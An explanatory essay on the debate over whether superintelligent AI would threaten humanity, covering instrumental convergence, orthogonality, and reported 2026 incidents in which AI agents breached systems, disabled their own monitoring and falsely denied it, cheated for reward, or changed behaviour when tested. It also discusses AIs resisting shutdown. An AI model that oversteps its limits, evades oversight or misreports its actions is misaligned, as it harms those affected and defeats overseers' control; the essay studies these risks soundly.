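# Common arguments that advanced AI will not threaten humanity, and the replies to them

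## What do the reassurances assume about advanced AI?

Some researchers warn that an AI far more capable than people could wipe out humanity or take permanent control of its future. Many others accept that such a superintelligence may be built, but offer reassurances that humanity will still be safe. They argue that several AIs will check one another, or that an AI will trade with humans, respect their property, study them, keep them as pets, or move into space and leave Earth alone.

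Superintelligence means an AI, not yet built, that far surpasses the best humans at nearly every mental task. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They suggest that a superintelligence could be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. In late 2026 the best AI systems work for long stretches without supervision, match or beat specialists at much of programming and mathematics, and do a crucial part of the engineering behind new AI. A few researchers think AGI already exists, and many expect it within a decade.

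A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its makers or humanity would want. Taken literally, this definition covers nearly every AI anyone could build. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Researchers worry about far larger misalignment, in which an AI gives so little weight to humans losing control, or so much weight to some other goal, that it would accept that loss to achieve its goals.

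Saying that an AI has "goals" doesn't imply that it has feelings. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the danger published by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), counts a system as goal-oriented if it keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome. The chess program Stockfish does this on a chessboard, where it looks for another way to win if its opponent blocks its plan.

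### The argument from indifference

Most of the reassurances answer one argument, which runs like this:

1. A superintelligence will pursue goals, and nobody will have chosen them.
2. Most goals go better with more resources and less interference.
3. Humans use resources and can interfere.
4. So a superintelligence that is indifferent to humans will harm them, without hating them.

Nobody would have chosen the goals, because engineers do not write goals into a modern AI. They adjust a large network repeatedly until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. Small systems show how this goes wrong. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent earned reward for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants,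 and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it could not see the dry ones.

Thorstad, who collects these cases, doubts that they generalize to more capable systems, because they come from very simple ones, whereas a language model understands what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. MIRI would not be reassured, since an AI can answer an ethics test the way its developers want without sharing their values. Both points can be true, and it remains plausible but unproven that a superintelligence would have goals nobody chose.

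Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued against relying on a sufficiently intelligent AI to outgrow a foolish goal. His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and an AI could use all of that skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it implies that intelligence does not guarantee a sensible goal, but it does not show how likely a real AI is to have a foolish one.

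Bostrom's companion thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gain resources and to keep others from stopping them. Even a goal that sounds harmless, such as making 32 paperclips, can give an AI these reasons. After making the paperclips, the AI can still raise the odds that it has succeeded by testing them repeatedly. Each test adds less than the last, but if the AI gives up nothing by acquiring more resources and has nothing better to do, it will keep acquiring them and testing. It also has a reason to avoid shutdown, which would end the tests.

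Bostrom also wrote that the pull towards endless expansion is clearest for an AI that has no serious rivals and has technology that makes expansion easy. An AI among equals may not find expansion worthwhile, which bears directly on the hope that AIs will check one another. Bostrom admitted, though, that nobody fully understands the strategy of an AI among equals.

MIRI describes three ways an advanced AI could harm people without malice. People need air, water, food and sunlight to live, and an AI could put the same matter and energy to other uses. People could also threaten the AI, if only by building a second superintelligence with different goals. And an AI with nothing to fear from people might still build machinery so fast that the waste heat made Earth uninhabitable. MIRI compares people in this situation to crabgrass at a construction site. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's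 version, in which someone who bears ants no ill will floods an anthill for a hydroelectric project.

On this view, an AI's good behaviour early on is weak evidence that it will behave well later. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people as long as that helps it calculate more digits. Bostrom expects it to turn on them once it predicts that it could calculate more in a world without people.

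### Does useful mean pursued?

The argument is weakest in the step from power being useful to an AI to the AI pursuing it. Thorstad grants that power would help with most goals, but this doesn't establish that intelligent agents will tend to pursue power, much less that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The example shows that other values can stop an agent from pursuing something useful, but the dispute is over whether an AI would have such values.

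Mathematical proofs have closed only part of this gap. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known theorem in 2021. They measure the power of a situation by how well an agent could do from there, averaged across many possible reward functions. For example, suppose an agent can either enter a room with several further options or switch itself off permanently. For any assignment of rewards to these states, at least as many of its possible rearrangements favour the room as favour the off state.

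Thorstad replies by replacing the single off state with a huge network of harmless states, which the agent can never leave and in which it does nothing but count sheep. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour counting sheep. So either engineers have an easy fix, or (more plausibly) a sophisticated agent would notice that all the sheep-counting states are much alike. In that case, we can predict little about what a real agent will do by counting its options.

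Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis. He models agents with random final goals making choices in a decision tree, and finds that power is a convergent goal for them. In many situations, though, no suitable measure of power ranks all the options, so the thesis predicts nothing about the choice. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This is a problem for the reassurances, because a superintelligence may well be such an agent.

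Even then, the strength of the motive is unknown. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on instrumental convergence, concedes that knowing a motive's direction but not its magnitude yields "an incentive, not a prediction". Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts that advanced AI will be goal-directed enough for the argument to apply. The reassurances could still hold, because an AI may have a reason to take power and stronger reasons to leave humans alone.

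### Extinction, disempowerment and survival with control

People who argue about whether AI will "destroy" humanity often have different outcomes in mind. Extinction means nobody is left. Disempowerment means humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. Survival with control means people live alongside superintelligence and still decide what happens to them.

MIRI's research leaders think extinction is more than 90% likely unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who takes AI takeover seriously, thinks a takeover would have only about a 50% chance of killing most people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), Scott Alexander describes a slower outcome, with humanity "gradually fading into the background" as kings and nobles did. Tarsney points out that one might count disempowerment as a catastrophe in itself, whatever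 the AI then did with its power.

A reassurance can rule out one of these outcomes and leave another possible. For example, if an AI kept humans as pets, they would survive but no longer decide anything important.

| Why the argument fails, on this view | Reassurances of this kind | What they may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The AI will not want power | It is only a tool, or has modest aims | Other AIs, or people, that do want power |
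| Others will hold it back | Rival AIs check one another; law and property bind them | AIs that cooperate at humanity's expense |
| It will find humans useful | It trades with them, needs their work or studies them | Disempowerment, and extinction once the use runs out |
| It will care about humans | Intelligence makes it moral; it keeps humans as pets or honours them as parents | Disempowerment under a kindly ruler |
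| Sparing humans will cost it little | It leaves Earth alone; slight kindness or caution is enough | Disempowerment, with a small share of the universe for humans |

Some reassurances assume that an AI will not want power or that others will hold it back, and only these clearly leave humans in charge. Other reassurances assume that a superintelligence will find people useful, care about them, or need few resources to keep them alive. These are mostly reasons for it to let people live after it has taken control, although a truly moral AI might hand control back.

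Yudkowsky and Soares answer a long list of these hopes in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *Its Favorite Things*, they repeatedly reply that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. They do not claim that extinction is certain. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the book's title to a shout at a friend who is about to drink poison, though a doctor might, against the odds, save the friend. They expect most of the scenarios in which humans survive to be terrible anyway.

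### Who has to prove what?

Someone who holds that extinction is nearly certain has to show that practically every reassurance fails, while someone who holds only that the risk is too high to accept can grant that several of them might be right. Someone who says that humanity will be safe also has a lot to prove, because a reassurance has to hold for every superintelligence that anyone builds, and keep holding. A reassurance that works half the time may refute MIRI's estimate, but it would not make anyone safe.

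The case for danger has many places where it could break. Thorstad works from a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith with six premises:

- powerful, agentic AI becomes feasible by 2070
- people have strong incentives to build it
- aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive
- some misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways
- the problem grows into the full disempowerment of humanity
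- that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe

A critic needs to refute only one of them. Alexander thinks this sort of objection is reasonable, but he finds it hard to choose probabilities that put the chance of the full nightmare in the next decade below 5–10%. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%. He also admits that people routinely dismiss speculative disasters, and that this habit has a mixed record. It would have been right to dismiss fears of overpopulation, which led to the forced sterilisation of millions, but people were badly wrong to dismiss COVID in its first weeks.

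Nobody can check these percentages in the usual way. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares them with John Graunt's 1662 estimate that 36 of every 100 London children would die before the age of six, which anyone could recalculate from the parish records he used.

However, not knowing what goals an advanced AI will have does not make good and bad outcomes equally likely. MIRI compares that inference to saying that a lottery player has a 50% chance of winning because they will either win or lose. It believes most possible goals would turn out badly for humanity. The point about ignorance is fair, but the lottery comparison goes too far in assuming that goals are drawn at random. Developers choose training data and rewards to avoid that, and how far they succeed is an open question.

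### Is the case for doom falsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares lack evidence for their view. All three work at the AI company Mechanize, and they wrote in answer to critics who say that their work will destroy the world. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about systems earlier than a superintelligence, rather than for a hostile superintelligence itself, and they find no such theory. When an AI is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training made it act that way and that its real motives remain unknown. Barnett and colleagues object that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite bad behaviour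 by AIs, such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic rants. Barnett and colleagues think this behaviour resembles human misconduct, and so is poor evidence for alien drives.

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares had already addressed a related objection. A person who plays Stockfish cannot predict its moves, since that would take equal skill, but can easily predict that it will win. Because an outcome can be predictable even when the path to it is not, the example answers the demand for a detailed story of how an AI would defeat humanity. It is a much weaker reply to Barnett and colleagues. People can predict that Stockfish will win because they know that it plays to win and can look at its past games. A superintelligence's goal is unknown, and the two sides disagree about whether that goal would leave room for humans.

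The complaint also applies to most of the reassurances. For example, the claim that a superintelligence would keep humans as pets gives us no predictions about the chatbots of 2026.

Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues cited AIs that knowingly broke rules to get reward, and leading systems that can often tell when people are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response. The rule-breaking does not refute Barnett and colleagues, who had already named that kind of cheating as a real risk. The awareness of tests matters more because it makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good motives, though it does not weaken the evidence from the good behaviour that millions of users see every day.

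More evidence could narrow the dispute if *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) is right that it is mostly about causes and forecasts. The study used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared about 7,500 pairs of conflicting optimistic and pessimistic arguments on existential risk. Of the root disagreements, 40% concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts, 19% concerned current facts and only 11% concerned values. For instance, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether humanity could recover from a failure.

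## Would AI want power at all?

LeCun also argues that people want power over one another because they evolved from social animals that competed for rank. AI did not evolve that way, he says, so it will want only what people build it to want, however intelligent it becomes.

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. Animals evolved intelligence because it helped them survive and breed, so in animals it comes with a survival instinct. An AI can be intelligent without that instinct. LeCun and Zador point out that orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely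 alone and the females do not seek dominance. Male elephants fight for dominance, while the females live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

LeCun later wrote on social media that politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, and that most of the staff don't want the leader's job. He expects engineers to design AI to be like those staff. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on AI and natural selection, points out that an intelligent machine might even have no aims and sit idle.

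The psychologist Steven Pinker holds much the same view. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* discusses an exchange in which he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes further. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he called the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is not alive and will not come to life any more than a toaster will.

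Despite rapid progress in AI, LeCun still isn't worried "at all" about it wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Later that month in Seoul, he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that progress will be too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction*). But those claims are about ability and speed, so they would be little comfort once AI was capable enough to take control.

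Pinker continued the argument in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he accepts that AI has real dangers but warns that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. In November he returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

### The robot that fetches coffee

The usual reply is that power is useful for nearly any goal, so an AI could seek it without wanting to dominate. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, made this argument to LeCun and Zador on Facebook in 2019, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person.

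Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*, the robot can expect 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is better however small *p* is, as long as it is above zero, even though Russell gave the robot no hatred, survival instinct or love of power.

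LeCun and Zador replied, in effect, that this calculation is incomplete. Zador argued that killing people is risky because others would retaliate. LeCun argued that engineers would put safeguards into the robot's objective, and that omitting them would be like building a car without brakes. Let *r* be the chance that retaliation stops the robot from delivering the coffee, and let *c* be the penalty for harming someone. Pressing the button is now worth 1 − *r* − *c*, so the robot presses it only if *p* is greater than *r* + *c*, and never if *c* is greater than 1.

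Retaliation is a weak deterrent for an AI far more capable than the people who might retaliate. Zador answered that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell pointed out that we want to avoid this too. The forcefield would keep people from stopping the robot. The penalty therefore has to cover every way of preventing human interference, including ways nobody has thought of.

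Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, explains why that is difficult in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Suppose an AI has a main goal and a safety rule written in ordinary language. There is no problem if it can easily reach the goal under any reading of the rule. Otherwise it has to search harder, and it is likely to find actions that satisfy the rule's wording but not its intent. Teams of lawyers find such loopholes for companies, and Bengio expects a superintelligence to be better at it than the best of them.

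LeCun proposed fixing such gaps as they appear. He said that Facebook, where he then worked, had stopped maximizing clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this proved his point, because a company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both were right, but Facebook's software could not resist the change, whereas a superintelligence might have both a reason and the means to resist.

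LeCun also expects machines to be easier to control than people, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly. Engineers can't do this with today's language models, because nobody wrote their goals down. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, LeCun describes the kind of AI he wants to build, which would have an internal model of the world. A person would specify a target, and the AI would search for a sequence of actions that leads to it. Engineers could inspect and change this explicit target more easily than a language model's goals. However, Russell's example is about this kind of machine, which searches for whatever actions reach its target.

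LeCun also argued in the Facebook exchange that a subgoal is a much weaker drive than a built-in goal, and that if it weren't, orangutans would try to dominate too. But an orangutan can't foresee what it could do with control of a government or a power grid. People work for decades to get money because they can foresee what they could do with it, even though evolution gave them no instinct for it.

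### Only what people build it to want

Even if an AI wants only what people build it to want, someone might build it to want power. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio asks how we could be sure that nobody will ever give a superhuman AI a survival goal. In a later essay, he suggests that a small minority might do so because they value intelligence over humanity and would welcome AI overlords. Someone has already told an AI agent, Chaos-GPT, to destroy humanity, although the instruction was a joke and the agent was nowhere near capable of carrying it out.

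Bengio agrees with Andreessen that an AI could be just a tool. It might answer questions truthfully and have no goals of its own. But programmers can easily turn such a tool into an agent by writing software that keeps prompting it for what to do next and acts on the answers. Auto-GPT did this with ChatGPT in 2023.

LeCun's comparison with loyal staff assumes that engineers know how to build loyalty into an AI. Human staff also have reasons to behave that a superintelligence might lack. They depend on their employer for pay, they are subject to the law, and they would probably lose if they tried to seize power. Even so, some dictators started out as trusted subordinates and hid their ambitions until their positions were secure.

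The argument from evolution also has a logical gap. Alexander Turner, who later proved the theorem about power and options, pointed out in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* that even if evolution produces a survival instinct, it does not follow that nothing else can. But he thought LeCun and Zador were right to ask why an objective chosen by people must reward power-seeking. He thought the two sides should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that an AI learns to do it.

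AI may not stay free of natural selection, either. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes a warning by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry that AI able to evolve might become dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence. If AIs copied themselves with variations, the ones best at spreading and avoiding deletion would become more common, whatever their makers wanted. But while people do the selecting, they can select against a drive for power. Breeders made dogs docile, and companies have reason to discard models that customers can't control.

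### Weak and inconsistent goals

Katja Grace's objection is harder to answer, because she accepts that a perfect goal-seeker would usually want power. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she doubts that real AIs will be enough like one.

The perfect goal-seeker is a utility maximizer, which always does whatever it expects to score highest on a single measure of value. No physical machine can fully do this, because the calculation is far too large. Grace calls anything that pushes towards a goal without being a utility maximizer a pseudo-agent, including people. A thermostat is a very weak pseudo-agent, and a better one might also control the windows. A system much closer to a utility maximizer would keep the room at 68°F by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a vast mining empire.

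Grace thinks many useful systems could stay near the weak end. For example, a robot could tidy a house by following an enormous list of rules about how to move in each situation. It would usually leave the house tidy, but it would not look for new ways to do so, and none of its rules would lead it to make itself more single-minded. A more sophisticated AI might behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It would plan strategy and forecast sales, but it would not build nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because the behaviour it was designed to follow doesn't include that.

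Some researchers expect such systems to become more consistent over time, since an agent with inconsistent preferences works against its own goals. Grace replies that this pressure is finite, and that we would have to find out how quickly it changes a given system. The pressure also may not always lead to consistency. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. These preferences form a circle, which remains even if the AI notices that it is confused about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Grace admits that such changes are probably rarer than ones that help.

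Grace also doubts that companies will want the most single-minded AI they can get. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If highly single-minded AIs tend to cause disasters, they should also cause many smaller problems for their users, who would then choose tamer ones. Users' choices offer only partial protection, because some of the harm falls on other people. Grace expects the market to produce AIs with more agency than is best for society.

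If Grace is right, the reply to LeCun needs an AI that does several things at once:

- aims at results in the world, rather than just at producing a good answer
- looks for new ways to get those results, including ways that its training never covered
- does so consistently, and over a long enough time for extra power to pay off
- has no other value strong enough to hold it back

An AI could be dangerous without fully meeting these conditions. Grace says that humans may not be very far along the range from thermostat to maximizer, yet they are already alarming.

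### Does training for long tasks produce such an AI?

In 2022 Grace described a possible future in which customers mostly wanted systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change anything in the world. Companies now sell agents that work on a task for hours. This makes that future less likely, but it doesn't show how close those agents are to maximizers. Grace said she didn't know what kind of agent machine learning most naturally produces, but she guessed that the systems of the time were more like the rule-following robot.

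Training on long tasks probably makes an AI more resourceful. A fixed list of rules would fail at a long programming job, because unexpected obstacles keep coming up. If developers reward an AI for finishing the job, they favour one that gets round these obstacles. The AI also has to break the job into subgoals, which Bengio says existing algorithms can already do, though not optimally.

A reward for finishing a job gives an AI no direct reason to care about what happens afterwards. LeCun made this point about the coffee robot, which has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. An agent might pursue a task relentlessly but lose all interest once it is done. Such an agent would be unlikely to plan patiently for world domination, although it could still do serious harm before it finished. This argument weakens as tasks get longer, because an agent with a year-long task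 has much more use for extra power than one with an afternoon's work.

### What AI agents did in 2026

AI agents repeatedly overstepped their limits in 2026. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, mostly from May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

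LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed their sandboxes, the closed computing environments that should have contained them, and called such incidents "totally preventable". Better sandboxes might well have prevented some of the incidents. But if LeCun is right, the agents did harm by pursuing tasks that people gave them, without any instinct to dominate, as Russell's example predicts. Whether engineers can keep containing agents as they become more capable remains in dispute.

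Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are harder to interpret. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said that this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning trying too hard to finish a task, but that it had no satisfying explanation. An agent that wanted power would have a reason to weaken its monitoring, but so would an agent that merely found the monitoring in its way. The false denial is worrying either way, because people rely partly on agents' reports to find out what went wrong.

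An agent would show stronger evidence of ambition if it gathered money, computing power or access that its task didn't require, tried to keep them afterwards, or pursued the same hidden aim across unrelated jobs. Breaking a rule to finish an assigned job doesn't show any of this. We also can't estimate how common overstepping is from the 19 cases unless we know how many tasks the agents carried out without trouble.

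Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, claimed that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, it also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

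METR did not conclude that the models want power. But its main reason for thinking the risk of an AI seizing power is low gets weaker as models become more capable. If LeCun and Pinker are right, the risk should stay low even then.

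## Would a more intelligent AI be more moral?

An AI that could seize power might decide not to because it would be wrong. A superintelligence would presumably understand ethics better than any human, just as it would understand physics better, so perhaps it would also behave better. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that nobody can count on this. The opposing view is the argument from moral convergence, which has four premises:

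1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent AI will discover them.
3. Discovering them will move the AI to act on them.
4. They favour the survival of humans.

The argument that a more intelligent AI would be more moral, and therefore safe, depends on four premises. There must be moral truths for the AI to discover. Intelligence must lead to them, or a superintelligence could be as wrong about ethics as anyone else. The AI must also act on these truths rather than ignore them, and they must not imply that the world would be better without people. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, and thought they were independent, would give all four together about a 41% chance of being true.

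### Are there moral truths, and would an AI find them?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, and anti-realists deny this. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality. It found that 65% accepted or leaned towards realism and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. So realism, the argument's first premise, is respectable but unsettled. If realism is false, an AI could still share human values, as people from the same culture often do, but intelligence alone would give it no reason to share them.

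The second premise has some support from history. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany, although Dung notes exceptions such as Werner Heisenberg. Aaronson thinks anyone who believes goals and intelligence are unrelated in practice can't also believe that education makes people better. But many of the great scientists of the period were Jewish or had Jewish colleagues, so they had reasons to oppose the Nazis that had little to do with intelligence.

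The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, removing an AI's moral sense might damage its other abilities. Railton doesn't claim that every superintelligence would be moral.

A false theory in physics eventually makes a prediction that fails, but philosophers have no agreed test that a false moral theory would fail. A superintelligence might produce better moral arguments than we do and still have no way to tell which starting assumptions are right.

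The philosopher David Chalmers traces the dispute back to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that a perfectly rational being could want anything at all, while Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence goes with rationality, Chalmers writes, an explosion of intelligence should bring an explosion of morality. But he notes that intelligence might not go with Kant's kind of rationality, which may have morality built into it. And even if intelligence does limit what an agent can value, the values it favours need not be moral ones. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He also points out that Kant's view has a drawback for AI safety, because a more intelligent AI might reject the values people gave its predecessors.

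### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control refers to general intelligence, the kind humans have, but at a higher level. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept both claims on these readings, but say that the claims then don't form a valid argument.

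Müller and Cannon also think the argument fails if "intelligence" has the same meaning throughout. If it means general intelligence, a more intelligent AI should be able to reflect on its goals and change them, as humans can. Someone raised to count grains of sand, for example, could come to see that it was pointless. If intelligence is only instrumental, they doubt that it would make an AI dangerous. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to think about more than the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They see no reason why an AI that could do this couldn't also ask whether winning at Go is worth it.

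Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a much-improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. According to the case for AI risk, it could work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill all humans to improve its chances of winning, but it couldn't think that world domination would cause suffering, or that some things matter more than Go. They find it arbitrary to allow the first kind of thought and exclude the second.

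But the case for risk doesn't depend on that line. AlphaGo+++ could know that domination would cause suffering and still give suffering no weight. One of the missing thoughts Müller and Cannon list is that killing all humans has negative utility, but this would be false for an AI that values only winning. Dung similarly replies that a superintelligence that wants only paperclips may be able to reconsider its goal but has no motive to change it, because a change would probably lead to fewer paperclips. Skill at prediction and planning in every domain is enough to make such an AI dangerous, so the argument can use "intelligence" in one sense throughout.

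Müller and Cannon argue more convincingly that people do change their goals. Dung suggests that our final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This account of human motivation leaves out too much, since hunger strikers will starve for a cause. Dung also replies, more convincingly, that developers train most leading AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to increase a reward that its developers define. The reward can be almost anything, even a score in a video game. Some systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing properly, and becoming very skilled at this pointless task didn't lead them to change their goal.

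Dung admits that this may not hold for a superintelligence. Perhaps only some rewards can train an AI to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks, in which case its abilities would limit its goals somewhat. Nobody knows whether those limits would exclude goals that are dangerous to humans. Müller and Cannon don't conclude that AI is safe. They accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, and they think existential risk is worth investigating because their argument might be wrong.

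### Would knowing what is right move an AI to do it?

A good con artist knows what their victims consider honest and uses that knowledge to win their trust. Learning more about honesty would make the con artist better at deceiving people. In the same way, an AI could predict what people call right without caring about it.

Some philosophers, called internalists, think that a sincere moral judgment always comes with some motivation to act on it. The mathematician Olle Häggström pointed out that if they are right, and moral truths exist and can be known, a superintelligence would know those truths and therefore want to act on them. In the 2020 survey, 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism. If internalism and realism were unrelated, about 27% would hold both views, but Dung thinks the real figure is lower because realists are less likely to be internalists.

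Many internalists claim only that a psychologically normal or practically rational person would feel some motivation to act on their moral judgments, which other motives could outweigh. An AI might not be normal or rational in this sense, or might want something else more. But Dung argues that even the strongest form of internalism wouldn't help. Strong internalists accept that a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it, but they say that such a professor isn't making genuine moral judgments. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism therefore makes the third premise true by definition but undermines the second, because an AI could be brilliant at ethics without making any genuine moral judgments.

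Language models already show a gap between moral judgment and action. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes a test that asks a model, as an observer, whether an action is wrong, then puts the model in the position of the person acting. A model can condemn the action and then take it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models gave sophisticated moral justifications for much cruder choices. It suggests that training has taught models to sound like mature moral thinkers without the development that normally produces such reasoning, which it calls "moral ventriloquism". People also fail to live up to their principles, so the gap doesn't show that a model has no moral motivation, but it does mean that we can't infer a model's conduct from its answers to ethical questions.

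In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three other reasons an AI might behave well. It might find kindness useful for its goals, keep a benevolent disposition it already had, or value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each reason insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately designed for it.

### Would a moral AI spare humans?

Even a perfectly moral AI might not put humans first. Chalmers notes that if an AI valued human existence only as it valued all conscious or intelligent life, our chances of survival would be unclear. An AI that wanted as much wellbeing in the world as possible would count the suffering of the tens of billions of animals that people raise and kill for food each year. It would also count the wellbeing of other AIs, if they have any. If AIs could produce more wellbeing than humans from the same energy, it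 would have a moral reason to give the energy to AIs.

A moral theory based on rights leads to a different conclusion, because it forbids killing people even when their deaths would increase total wellbeing. An AI that followed it would let humans live, but it might still stop us from farming animals, or insist that AIs get a say in how the world is run. In *Living with artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold want machines to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman, but ask whether such machines would end up policing our values, which would disempower us even if the machines were right.

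Müller and Cannon think there are arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. They don't advocate this view, and they note that extinction might not involve harming anyone. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more relaxed about the prospect. He has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed us all, since humans also succeeded earlier forms of life.

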